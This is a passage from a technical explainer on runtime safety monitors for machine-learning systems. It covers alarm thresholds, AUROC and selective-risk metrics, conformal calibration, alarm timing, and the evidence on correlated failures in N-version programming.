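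The company can measure drift in accuracy without either bias by having someone carefully check a random sample. Suppose the model normally gets 2% of invoices wrong and the company checks 200 a week. It would expect to find 4 mistakes in a normal week and 8 if the error rate doubled. But chance alone produces 8 or more in about one normal week in twenty, so a single bad week is weak evidence of drift. Over four weeks, a doubled error rate would produce about 32 mistakes instead of 16, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance.

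Late outcomes also show what the faster monitors miss. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend storing logs from every monitored data path so that engineers can study undetected failures and improve the monitors. These logs must include some cases that raised no alarm, because missed faults appear only among those cases.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors tests how well they recognise out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should instead be tested on how well they detect wrong outputs, because those are what matter for safety. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, in which case an alarm discards a good result. It may also fail on an input that closely resembles its training data, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs will miss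 the failure.

They also find the idea of an unfamiliar input too vague to test against. When they brightened a set of small photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, but nothing marked the step at which the photographs became out-of-distribution. It is usually much easier to tell whether a label is right.

To see how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues worked out what a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would achieve. They combined each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three of new kinds of objects, three of altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three of images modified to fool the network. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a monitor that rejected exactly those.

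Even this ideal monitor typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors on new kinds of objects. It did worse with altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers. When the researchers compared six real monitors, ranking them by how well they recognised unfamiliar images gave a different order from ranking them by how well they caught errors. A team that picks a monitor by its published out-of-distribution results may therefore miss one that catches more errors.

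The 7% probably makes the ideal monitor look better than it is. The test sets contain many new objects, all of which the network necessarily gets wrong and the monitor catches by definition. Suppose instead that only 100 of 10,000 images show new objects and that the network gets 5% of the other 9,900 wrong. It would then make 595 errors, and the ideal monitor would catch 100 of them, or 17%.

Guérin and colleagues also recommend building monitors without the training examples that the network itself gets wrong, so that the monitors do not learn to treat these as normal. Leaving these examples out raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average, without making its alarms noticeably less reliable. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, likewise counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions, whether or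 not the input is familiar.

Newer results on a harder task support the same conclusion. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors on a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. Three out-of-distribution methods hardly helped. In the images they accepted, the detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people. The researchers' own monitor, which compares the detector's activations with those of a general-purpose vision model, raised the figure to 84.5%.

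The new monitor had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples of the detector's failures. The measure also ignores how many images a monitor refuses, so a monitor that refused every crowded photograph would score well. The new monitor's lead shrank on unfamiliar images. It scored 71.4% in rain, snow and fog, compared with 67.3% to 68.3% for the others, and two of the older methods did better than it on sketches.

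### What input monitors are still good for

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues suggests that monitoring inputs can be useful even when wrong outputs are the main concern. They tested three monitors: the check on operating conditions, the check on four image properties, and a box monitor on the detector's internal values. They published the results as shares of all images. To get the rates below, we divided these by the shares of images that the detector got wrong or right.

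| Test images | Detector wrong on | Monitor | Wrong results caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 20% | Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Ordinary | 20% | Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| Ordinary | 20% | All three together | 48% | 39% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | Image properties | 96% | 94% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | Internal values | 27% | 13% |
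| Heavy sensor noise | 82% | Image properties | 100% | 100% |
| Heavy sensor noise | 82% | Internal values | 6% | 46% |

On ordinary images, the check on image properties flagged wrong and right results at almost the same rate, so it was about as useful as flagging images at random. This fits the argument of Guérin and colleagues. The box monitor caught as many errors with fewer than half the false alarms.

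Heavy noise reversed the order. The check on image properties rejected everything, which is sensible when the detector is wrong on 82% of the images. The box monitor missed nearly all the errors and flagged correct results more often than wrong ones, possibly because it examines only the objects the detector reports and so has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway completely.

An input monitor is thus better for deciding whether to use the component in current conditions than for detecting individual mistakes. It can cause many correct results to be discarded. In heavy fog, the monitor rejected almost all the images, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable for rare conditions, but they consider the overall number of false alarms too high for safety-critical use.

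Input monitors matter most where nobody can check the output. For example, when a network estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, no rule can tell at the time whether "11 years" is right, but a monitor can check that the image is an X-ray, shows a hand and has normal exposure. Ferreira and colleagues add that the model must be reliable on normal inputs. If it often fails on normal X-rays, checking the image gives little protection.

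### Fog, a stuck camera and a costume

A car with a camera-based pedestrian detector and a radar is driving at 50 km/h in three separate incidents. In the first, thick fog hides people in the distance. In the second, the camera keeps delivering its last image. In the third, someone crosses the road in an inflatable dinosaur costume, and the detector detects nothing there. The table shows each monitor's expected response.

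| Monitor | Thick fog | Stuck camera | Costume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and latency | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Comparison of successive images | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Brightness and other image properties | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Reconstruction error | Probably an alarm | No alarm | Probably no alarm |
| Mahalanobis distance for the whole image | Probably an alarm | No alarm | Uncertain |
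| Confidence in reported objects | Uncertain | No alarm | No alarm |
| Consistency over time | Alarm if people flicker in and out | Alarm if it includes the car's own motion | No alarm |
| Comparison with the radar | Alarm if the radar registers a person | Alarm once the scene has changed | Alarm if the radar registers the person |

Fog changes the whole image, so monitors that look at the whole image have a good chance of catching the errors it causes, at least when the fog is dense. In the runway experiment, the check on image properties caught 96% of the errors in heavy fog but only 37% in the lightest fog.

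Most of the sophisticated methods miss the stuck camera because its image shows a normal street scene. The detector keeps running, its activations are familiar and its confidence is high. Comparing each image with the previous one reveals the fault, because the noise in a working camera's images varies slightly, so two are almost never identical. The car's motion provides another check. A parked van 30 metres ahead should be 16 metres ahead one second later and look almost twice as large, but in the frozen image it stays the same size. Unlike the image comparison, this check stops working when the car waits at a traffic light.

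The costume is hard to detect because it is small. At a distance it may cover 40 by 80 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, or 0.15% of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that an autoencoder's error is normally about 0.010, ranging from 0.008 to 0.012, and is ten times the normal value inside the costume. The average for the whole image rises only to about 0.0101, well within the normal range. There is also no confidence score to check, because the detector has not reported an object. The radar offers the best chance, since it measures an echo from something that the camera network has not reported.

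If the detector had recognised the person in the dinosaur costume as a pedestrian, a monitor sensitive enough to flag the costume would have raised a false alarm. The radar comparison would not have, because it checks for missed detections, regardless of the person's appearance.

A team with a small budget could start by comparing successive images, monitoring image properties and checking the camera network's output against radar. These checks need little computation and together have a fair chance of detecting the problem in each of the three incidents. They would still miss the woman with the bicycle if the radar check compares only positions, because the camera network does report an object where she is walking. To catch that error, the check must also compare the object's label with its movement, or someone must find the wrong label later in a sample of stored images.

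## Setting the alarm threshold

Most of the monitors in the previous section produce a score, such as a reconstruction error or an energy score, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that someone has to set. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct results.

To choose the threshold, a team needs scored results that people have checked. For each possible threshold, the team works out what share of the wrong results the monitor would miss and what share of the correct ones it would flag, then plots one against the other. The checked results must include enough errors to estimate the first share well. If 2% of an invoice reader's results are wrong, 1,000 checked invoices contain about 20 errors. If the monitor catches 16 of them, its true detection rate may be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

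The table shows three points on such a curve for 100,000 invoices, of which the model reads 2,000 wrongly (all numbers are illustrative).

| Threshold | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 1,000 | 980 | 51% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 400 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 100 | 19,600 | 9% |

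The best threshold depends on the cost of checking an alarm and the cost of missing an error. Suppose a clerk checks every flagged invoice for 2 euros and always gets it right, while a missed error costs 50 euros. The total cost is about 54,000 euros with the high threshold, 33,000 with the medium one and 48,000 with the low one. Moving from medium to low catches 300 more errors but adds 15,000 alarms, so each extra error caught costs 100 euros. The low threshold is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than that. By the same calculation, the high threshold is the best of the three if a missed error costs less than about 15 euros.

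One monitor may need different thresholds for different responses. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for software agents repeating the same steps. At a high threshold, it caught only 11.3% of failed runs but raised no false alarms, which suits an automatic restart. At a lower threshold, it caught 85.2% of failed runs, and 86.4% of its alarms were real, which may be good enough for alerting a person. However, most runs in this dataset seem to have failed, so random alarms would usually be right too. The study reports a lift of only 1.02 at the lower threshold, which by the usual definition means that the monitor's alarms were right barely more often than random ones.

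### Why AUROC alone misleads

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong result has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so assigning scores at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, whereas a deployed monitor uses only one. It also ignores how common errors are. If only 0.1% of the invoices were wrong, the medium threshold would still catch 80% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the AUROC would not change. But only 80 of the 5,075 alarms (1.6%) would be real. For such cases, Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the share of alarms that are real.

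A high AUROC can also come from a shortcut in the test data. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms controlled by networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Every failed attempt ran until the time limit of 220 steps, while successful attempts usually ended much earlier. A score that only counted the steps therefore reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000, although it could not warn of anything. When the researchers compared only the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of one real monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

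### Answering or abstaining

Selective prediction treats the model and its monitor as one system that either answers or abstains. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) gives the two standard measures. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers on input x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 if the model's output is wrong and 0 if it is right. With E for the average over all inputs,

coverage = E[g(x)]

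selective risk = E[ℓ · g(x)] / E[g(x)].

Coverage here means the share of inputs the system answers, not detection coverage. With the medium threshold, the invoice reader answers on 93,500 invoices and gets 400 wrong, so its coverage is 93.5% and its selective risk is 0.43%. The high threshold gives 98.0% coverage and 1.02% selective risk, and the low threshold gives 78.5% and 0.13%.

A team can set a limit on the risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. If the company accepts at most 0.5% wrong amounts among the invoices it pays automatically, it should choose the medium threshold. If its clerks have time for only 2,000 invoices, it has to choose the high one.

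Researchers disagree about whether to judge monitors by the risk-coverage curve. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) prefers it to the AUROC. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) objects that a more accurate model gets a better curve even if its monitor is no better at spotting mistakes. It instead uses the AUROC and the false-alarm rate at which a monitor catches 80% of errors. Both positions are reasonable, because the curve is suited to comparing complete systems and the other measures to comparing monitors for the same model.

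The area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to errors among the results with the least suspicious scores. If one of the first ten is wrong, the selective risk at that point is 10%, although the system has made only one mistake. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. With 100,000 invoices, that one mistake then counts as 0.001%.

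### When the fallback also fails

The clerk in the cost example never makes a mistake. A real fallback does, and it also has to handle the correct results that the monitor flagged. With the medium threshold the monitor catches 1,600 errors, misses 400 and raises 4,900 false alarms, so the fallback receives 6,500 cases. If it fails on each with probability r, the total number of failures is

400 + 6,500r.

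Without the monitor there would be 2,000 failures. The total with the monitor is the same when r is 1,600/6,500, or about 25%, and above that there are more failures with the monitor than without it. This limit equals the share of alarms that are real, because each alarm replaces a result that has about a 25% chance of being wrong with one that has a chance r of being wrong, which helps only if r is smaller.

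The team has to measure r on flagged cases, because these tend to be difficult. Suppose the fallback is an older program that misreads 10% of the flagged invoices the model read correctly, but 60% of those the model misread, because bad scans cause errors in both. The fallback then misreads 490 invoices in the first group and 960 in the second. Together with the 400 errors the monitor missed, this makes 1,850 failures, only 150 fewer than the 2,000 without a monitor.

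Improving the model can also make a useful monitor harmful. Suppose a new version gets only 0.5% of the invoices wrong, while the monitor still catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct results. The monitor now catches 400 errors and raises 4,975 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms are real. With a fallback that fails 10% of the time, the system has about 640 failures, compared with 500 without the monitor. The team would need to raise the threshold or find a better fallback.

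Counting failures is not enough if a false alarm mainly costs time or money. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived a limit for robots that respond to an alarm by stopping, resetting and starting again. Let p be the share of attempts that would fail, d the share of those that the monitor catches, S the average saving from stopping a failing attempt early, and L the average loss from stopping a good one. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

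f* = p/(1 − p) × dS/L.

For one of their monitors, p was 13.7% and d was 87.9%. Its correct alarms came on average 87 steps before the time limit, saving about 0.09 times as much time as a reset takes. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 times as much time as a reset takes, which cancelled the savings from about 14 correct alarms. The monitor would therefore have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only 1.0%. The actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have broken even at a rate of only about 3%. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt at step 168 came much closer to breaking even than the monitor did.

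Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five of the usual measures of detection and timing, which favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. But in all 15 comparisons of cost, the monitors did no better than never intervening.

In these tests, every failed attempt ended in a timeout and nothing broke. A monitor that prevents damage can be worth using even with many more false alarms. Monitoring also had a net benefit in some tests with weakened robots, and the benefit was largest where 34% of attempts failed. Responding to alarms with a short scripted recovery movement instead of a reset reduced the net loss from monitoring by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not reliably turn it into a net gain for the stronger robots.

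### Conformal calibration, step by step

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on the checked data may, by chance, give more in operation. Conformal calibration uses a counting argument to allow for this. Suppose the company wants at most 5% of correctly read invoices to raise an alarm.

1. It collects 199 invoices that the model read correctly and that nobody used to train the model or the monitor.
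2. It calculates the monitor's score for each.
3. It sorts the scores from most to least suspicious and sets the threshold at the tenth.
4. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when a new score is above the threshold.

A new invoice that the model reads correctly raises a false alarm only if it is among the ten most suspicious of 200, counting itself and the 199 others. If it is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, the probability of a false alarm is at most 10/200, or 5%. In general, if the threshold flags k of n calibration examples, this limit is (k + 1)/(n + 1).

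The added 1 matters for small samples. With five examples, even a threshold that flags none of them guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1/6, or about 17%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robot monitors, reports no false-alarm rate for its real robot because it had only five calibration runs, and a 10% limit requires at least nine.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, so the true rate with a particular set of 199 could easily be 6% or 7%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a stricter one that lets a team require, say, 95% confidence that the rate stays within the limit. The stricter method usually needs more examples and misses more errors.

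A long task gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If the rate were 1% at each of 100 independent steps, 63% of good runs would trigger at least one. Schirmer and colleagues therefore treat a whole answer as one example and calibrate on its most suspicious step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also limits false alarms per run, but lets the threshold change during the run because a robot's normal scores change too. Combining monitors can also add false alarms. *ReAP* (2026) raises an alarm if either a detector of current failures or a predictor of future ones crosses its own threshold. If a team sets each to allow 5% false alarms, the pair may produce up to 10%.

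A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches errors, since one that flagged 5% of results at random would meet a 5% limit. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors on a language model's solutions to maths problems, with a false-alarm limit of 30%. A separate model trained to judge each step caught over 90% of the wrong answers, while a monitor using the language model's own word probabilities caught about half. A team that cares more about missed errors can set a limit on them instead, but needs enough examples of wrong results to calibrate it.

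### When operating data differ from calibration data

The counting argument assumes that the calibration and operating data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 200 invoices, including the new one, is equally likely. A new invoice layout, a dirty scanner or a model update can break this assumption. Calibration examples that are too similar can also break it. For example, 199 images from one drive provide much less information than images from 199 different drives.

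The resulting errors can be large. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one monitor's threshold for 5% false alarms, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, a monitor that updated itself during operation had a false-alarm rate of 8–9% in most simulated tests, but the rate rose to 19–37% when several conditions changed together.

In the invoice example, suppose a new scanner triples the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%. The monitor then raises 14,700 false alarms for the same 1,600 real ones, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 25% to 10%. A fallback that fails 15% of the time, which previously made the system safer, now makes it less safe.

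Updating the threshold as new data arrive can help, depending on which runs the team includes. When *Streaming Failure Forecasting* updated the threshold after every run, the high scores of failed runs raised it, and the monitor caught only 29% of failures. When the update used only successful runs, the monitor caught 94%, with a false-alarm rate of 8%. The second method requires the team to know soon after each run whether it succeeded, which is easier for a robot placing a cup on a shelf than for an invoice reader.

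### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose judging a monitor by its effect on the system around it. They give each possible situation a safety score and a mission score, which measures progress with the task. For every prediction, they add up the scores of everything that follows until the end of the trip. Write S for the safety total and M for the mission total. The three measures are averages over the test data:

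safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)

availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. In the simplest scoring, each undetected error loses one safety point and each false alarm loses one mission point. The medium threshold for the invoice reader then has a safety gain of 0.016, a residual hazard of 0.004 and an availability cost of 0.049. These figures repeat the table above, and the method becomes more useful when the scores reflect the actual consequences of errors and false alarms.

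Guérin and colleagues showed the difference in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars in each of 53 runs, most of which had faults such as smoke or noise added to the images. The monitor checked the contrast of the images and the consistency of the detections, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

| How the researchers scored the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
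|---|---|---|---|
| By wrong detections in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor performed much worse over whole runs than its per-image results suggest. It caught about three quarters of the errors in single images and flagged about 9% of the correct results, but it prevented only half of the collisions and cut driving time by 80%. A false-alarm rate of 9% per image is far too high when one alarm ends a run of 220 images.

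False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another of their tests, a drone that had lost its position looked for a place to land, and a monitor rejected places that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If the monitor rejected every place, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on each place separately, but about a third when scored on where the drone would finally land, because it sometimes rejected the only good place.

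The three measures apply to one model in one setting, and they depend on the scores the team chose and on how well the test data represent real operation. Their main advantage is that a reviewer can see and dispute those choices.

### Alarms that come in time

An alarm counts towards detection coverage only if

detection time + response time < time until the harm occurs.

Detection time includes waiting for the next input, calculating the score and any confirmation the designer requires. Suppose a camera delivers ten images a second and the monitor flags 80% of images with an error and 5% of the others. A designer might require three flagged images in a row to reduce false alarms. If the images were independent, the false-alarm rate for any three would fall to about 0.01%, but the monitor would take at least 0.2 seconds longer and would catch only 51% of errors within the first three images.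 Successive images are similar, so false alarms would actually fall by less. More thorough checks also take longer, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a robot may cause a collision by spending time on the diagnosis meant to prevent it.

Response time depends on the fallback. Sharifi and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 3 seconds to take over a vehicle at 30 miles per hour. If the hazard is 2.5 seconds away, this fallback is too slow even if detection is instant, so a test should count the error as missed.

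Forecasting violations can give a system more time to respond. Sharifi and colleagues predicted 3 seconds ahead whether a simulated car would leave its lane. When the alarm was based on the middle of the predicted range, their best model caught 63% of violations, and 88% of its alarms were real. When it was based on a value near the cautious end, which the true value should exceed only once in 200 cases, the model caught 98.5%, and 60.5% of its alarms were real. A team can therefore choose how cautious the forecast is, just as it chooses a threshold. The share of real alarms would probably be lower on ordinary roads, where violations are rarer than in the simulation, in which a third of episodes contained one. Each forecast took about 2 milliseconds. In the related aircraft test, the best results were worse at 12 seconds ahead than at 3.

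*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) required a much shorter warning, 0.25 seconds before an aircraft exceeded a limit. An alarm based on the limited quantity's predicted value worked better than one based on its current value. *ProbGuard* (2025) reports average warnings of up to 38.66 seconds before collisions in simulated driving. Long warnings are valuable only if the false-alarm rate stays acceptable, and warning time doesn't measure that rate.

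*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested how far ahead a monitor should look. The monitor reacted too late when it looked only one or two steps ahead. It wrongly rejected 8% of normal behaviour at four steps and 11% at six, but only 2% at eight. The success rates are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs per setting, so the drop at eight steps may be due to chance.

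Even an early alarm may come after the last chance to recover. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout each failed attempt and restarted it many times from each saved point. For one robot, only 14 of 66 failures contained a point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. The number rose to 34 when the scripted recovery movement was also an option. The last such point came at a median of about step 64, while the monitor from the break-even example raised its alarms at about step 133.

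### Errors that the model and the monitor share

All these calculations require a realistic estimate of the share of errors the monitor catches. An estimate can be much too high if the monitor was trained on the same data as the model.

The pedestrian detector from the first section learned to classify people walking beside a bicycle as bicycles. Suppose we add a monitor that compares new images with the training set. The training set contains 3,000 people walking beside a bicycle, so the monitor treats the next one as familiar and raises no alarm. A monitor that learns to predict the detector's mistakes also misses this error, because the labels mark "bicycle" as correct.

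Even with perfect labels, there is a second difficulty, because networks usually make fewer mistakes on their training data than on new data. If a detector is wrong on 0.1% of its 200,000 training images but on 2% of new ones, a monitor trained on those 200,000 images has only 200 mistakes to learn from, and these may differ from the ones that matter in operation. Developers should therefore keep separate data for training the monitor, and a further set for choosing its threshold.

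An experiment by Guérin and colleagues offers indirect evidence. They trained a network to classify small photographs and built a monitor from the network's internal features. On a test set that included photographs with altered brightness, their published scores imply that this monitor flagged about 23% of wrong answers and 23% of correct ones, no better than chance. A second monitor, built from the features of a separately trained autoencoder, flagged 57% of wrong answers and 45% of correct ones, only slightly better than chance. Both monitors learned from the same photographs as the network, so the experiment is stronger evidence of the danger of sharing features than of sharing data.

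A test can also miss errors if its labels contain the same mistakes as the detector's training labels. Suppose a detector makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, of which 1,200 come from the wrong bicycle labels and 800 from other causes (illustrative numbers). The monitor catches 10% of the first group and 80% of the second, for a total of 760 errors, or 38%. If the people who label the test images follow the same faulty instructions, they will mark the 1,200 bicycle errors as correct results. The test will then show only 800 errors, of which the monitor catches 640, and the team will report 80%. The 120 bicycle errors that the monitor caught will be counted as false alarms, in addition to 4,900 real ones. The team will therefore conclude that the monitor helps as long as the fallback fails on fewer than about 11% of flagged cases. The true limit is 13%, so the mistake here is small and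 on the safe side. The team's estimate of missed errors is much further off, at 160 instead of 1,240. To find the hidden errors, someone has to relabel a sample of the test images under independently written instructions.

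## Running several models and comparing their answers

A system that runs several models on the same input can take a vote, which masks an error because the other models outvote the faulty one. It can instead treat a disagreement as an alarm and switch to a fallback, using a second model to monitor the first.

Two models are enough to raise an alarm when their answers differ, but a vote needs a third to break the tie. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes two early systems that relied on an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wing for take-off and landing. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. In the Gothenburg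 area, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. An alarm was enough in both cases because there was a safe fallback. A system without one has to keep producing answers, so it needs a vote.

### What a vote gains

Suppose three models each get an input wrong with probability p, independently of one another. The vote fails if at least two are wrong:

- Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), where the 3 counts the possible pairs.
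- All three are wrong with probability p³.

If three models answer a yes-or-no question and each errs independently with probability p, their majority vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.05 this is 0.00725, about a seventh of a single model's error rate. If p is above one half, the vote does worse than a single model.

The formula assumes that two wrong models give the same wrong answer. If two of three models misread an invoice for 1,840 euros, one as 1,480 and the other as 1,340, all three answers differ and there is no majority. The system can then raise an alarm instead of paying the wrong amount.

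The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose a fifth of each model's errors are common to all three. Common errors then affect 1% of inputs, and each model makes its own errors on another 4%. The vote's error rate is approximately

0.01 + 3(0.04)² − 2(0.04)³ ≈ 0.015.

This approximation treats the models' own errors as independent and ignores their overlap with the shared errors, which changes the result by less than 0.0001. The fifth of errors that the models share doubles the vote's error rate and accounts for about two thirds of the errors that remain after voting. Using five models would reduce the rate to about 0.011, but adding more cannot bring it below 0.01.

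When models share errors, comparing them also detects fewer mistakes. With the same numbers, comparing model A with model B catches about 77% of A's errors, whereas it would catch 95% if all errors were independent. The comparison also flags about 4% of A's correct results. A is wrong in only half of the flagged cases, because two equally good models are equally likely to be the wrong one when they disagree.

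### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The idea of comparing separate calculations is older than electronic computers. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avižienis (1990) traces it to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who recommended that separate people do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. Avižienis began developing the idea for software at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975, and it soon became known as N-version programming. In this approach, several teams write the same program from one specification, and all the versions run in parallel.

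The method rests on what Avižienis calls its "fundamental conjecture", that independent programming efforts will rarely produce identical faults. To keep the efforts independent, he proposed that teams should not communicate with each other and should send their questions in writing to a coordinating team. The organisers can also require teams to use different languages, algorithms or tools.

Knight and Leveson tested a stronger assumption used in many reliability calculations, that the versions fail independently. In their experiment, published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program received radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Every version first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same common faults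 from every version.

The researchers then ran all 27 on one million further inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. At the published failure rates, independent versions would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

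Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. All the shared faults that the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

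Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson later reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for three versions with a vote, an improvement by a factor of about 18. Their data imply that the factor would have been more than 600 if the versions had failed independently. Engineers who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

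### The advocates' reply

Most of the criticism came from Avižienis and three of his former students, whom Knight and Leveson quote at length in their reply. The critics argued that the experiment tested a casual classroom process rather than proper N-version programming. They said that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity, since one program needed only 327 lines. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

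Knight and Leveson answered that their programmers had worked in isolation, some of them 3,000 miles apart. They added that their versions failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The flight-control study had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which limited how much the versions could differ.

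A later NASA experiment with 20 versions supports Knight and Leveson. It used a method close to their critics' own, and a group that included one of those critics again found that failures were not independent. The critics have better evidence for the narrower claim that a careful process reduces shared faults. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports on a later flight-control experiment that used strict communication rules and much more testing. An average group of three versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version. He gives a factor of only 4 for the NASA experiment, although the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply about 30. The programs also did different jobs, so we can't tell from these factors how much of the gain came from the process.

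In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently at extremely low failure rates. Critical aircraft systems are usually allowed at most one failure in a billion hours, and a single test system would need about 114,000 years to run that long.

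### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) offers an explanation for why programs can fail on the same inputs even when the teams that wrote them never communicated. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If two teams work independently, both versions fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, with E for the average and Var for the variance, gives

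P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value we would expect if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) say that inputs are probably never all equally hard.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.02, and 5% are hard, with θ = 0.62. The average error rate is again 0.05, but two versions now fail together on 2.0% of inputs instead of 0.25%. The table shows the results of a majority vote.

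| Number of versions | Error rate if all inputs are equally hard | Error rate with easy and hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 0.050 |

On hard inputs most versions are wrong, so each added version makes a majority vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. Five versions do slightly worse than three, and a very large number does no better than one. Adding models therefore doesn't always help.

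Bishop describes another way that versions can fail together, even if the mistakes inside them are independent. Suppose a program triggers an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If it wrongly evaluates one condition, the mistake affects the result only when all the others are false. The others are false on the same inputs for every version, so the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. If the others are all false on 10% of inputs, the versions fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The anti-missile program combined many conditions in this way, and Bishop suggests it may have been close to a worst case. A car that brakes when any of its detectors reports an obstacle has the same structure.

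Failures can also coincide less often than chance. Popov and Littlewood describe a later extension of the model in which the teams must use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance is then replaced by a covariance:

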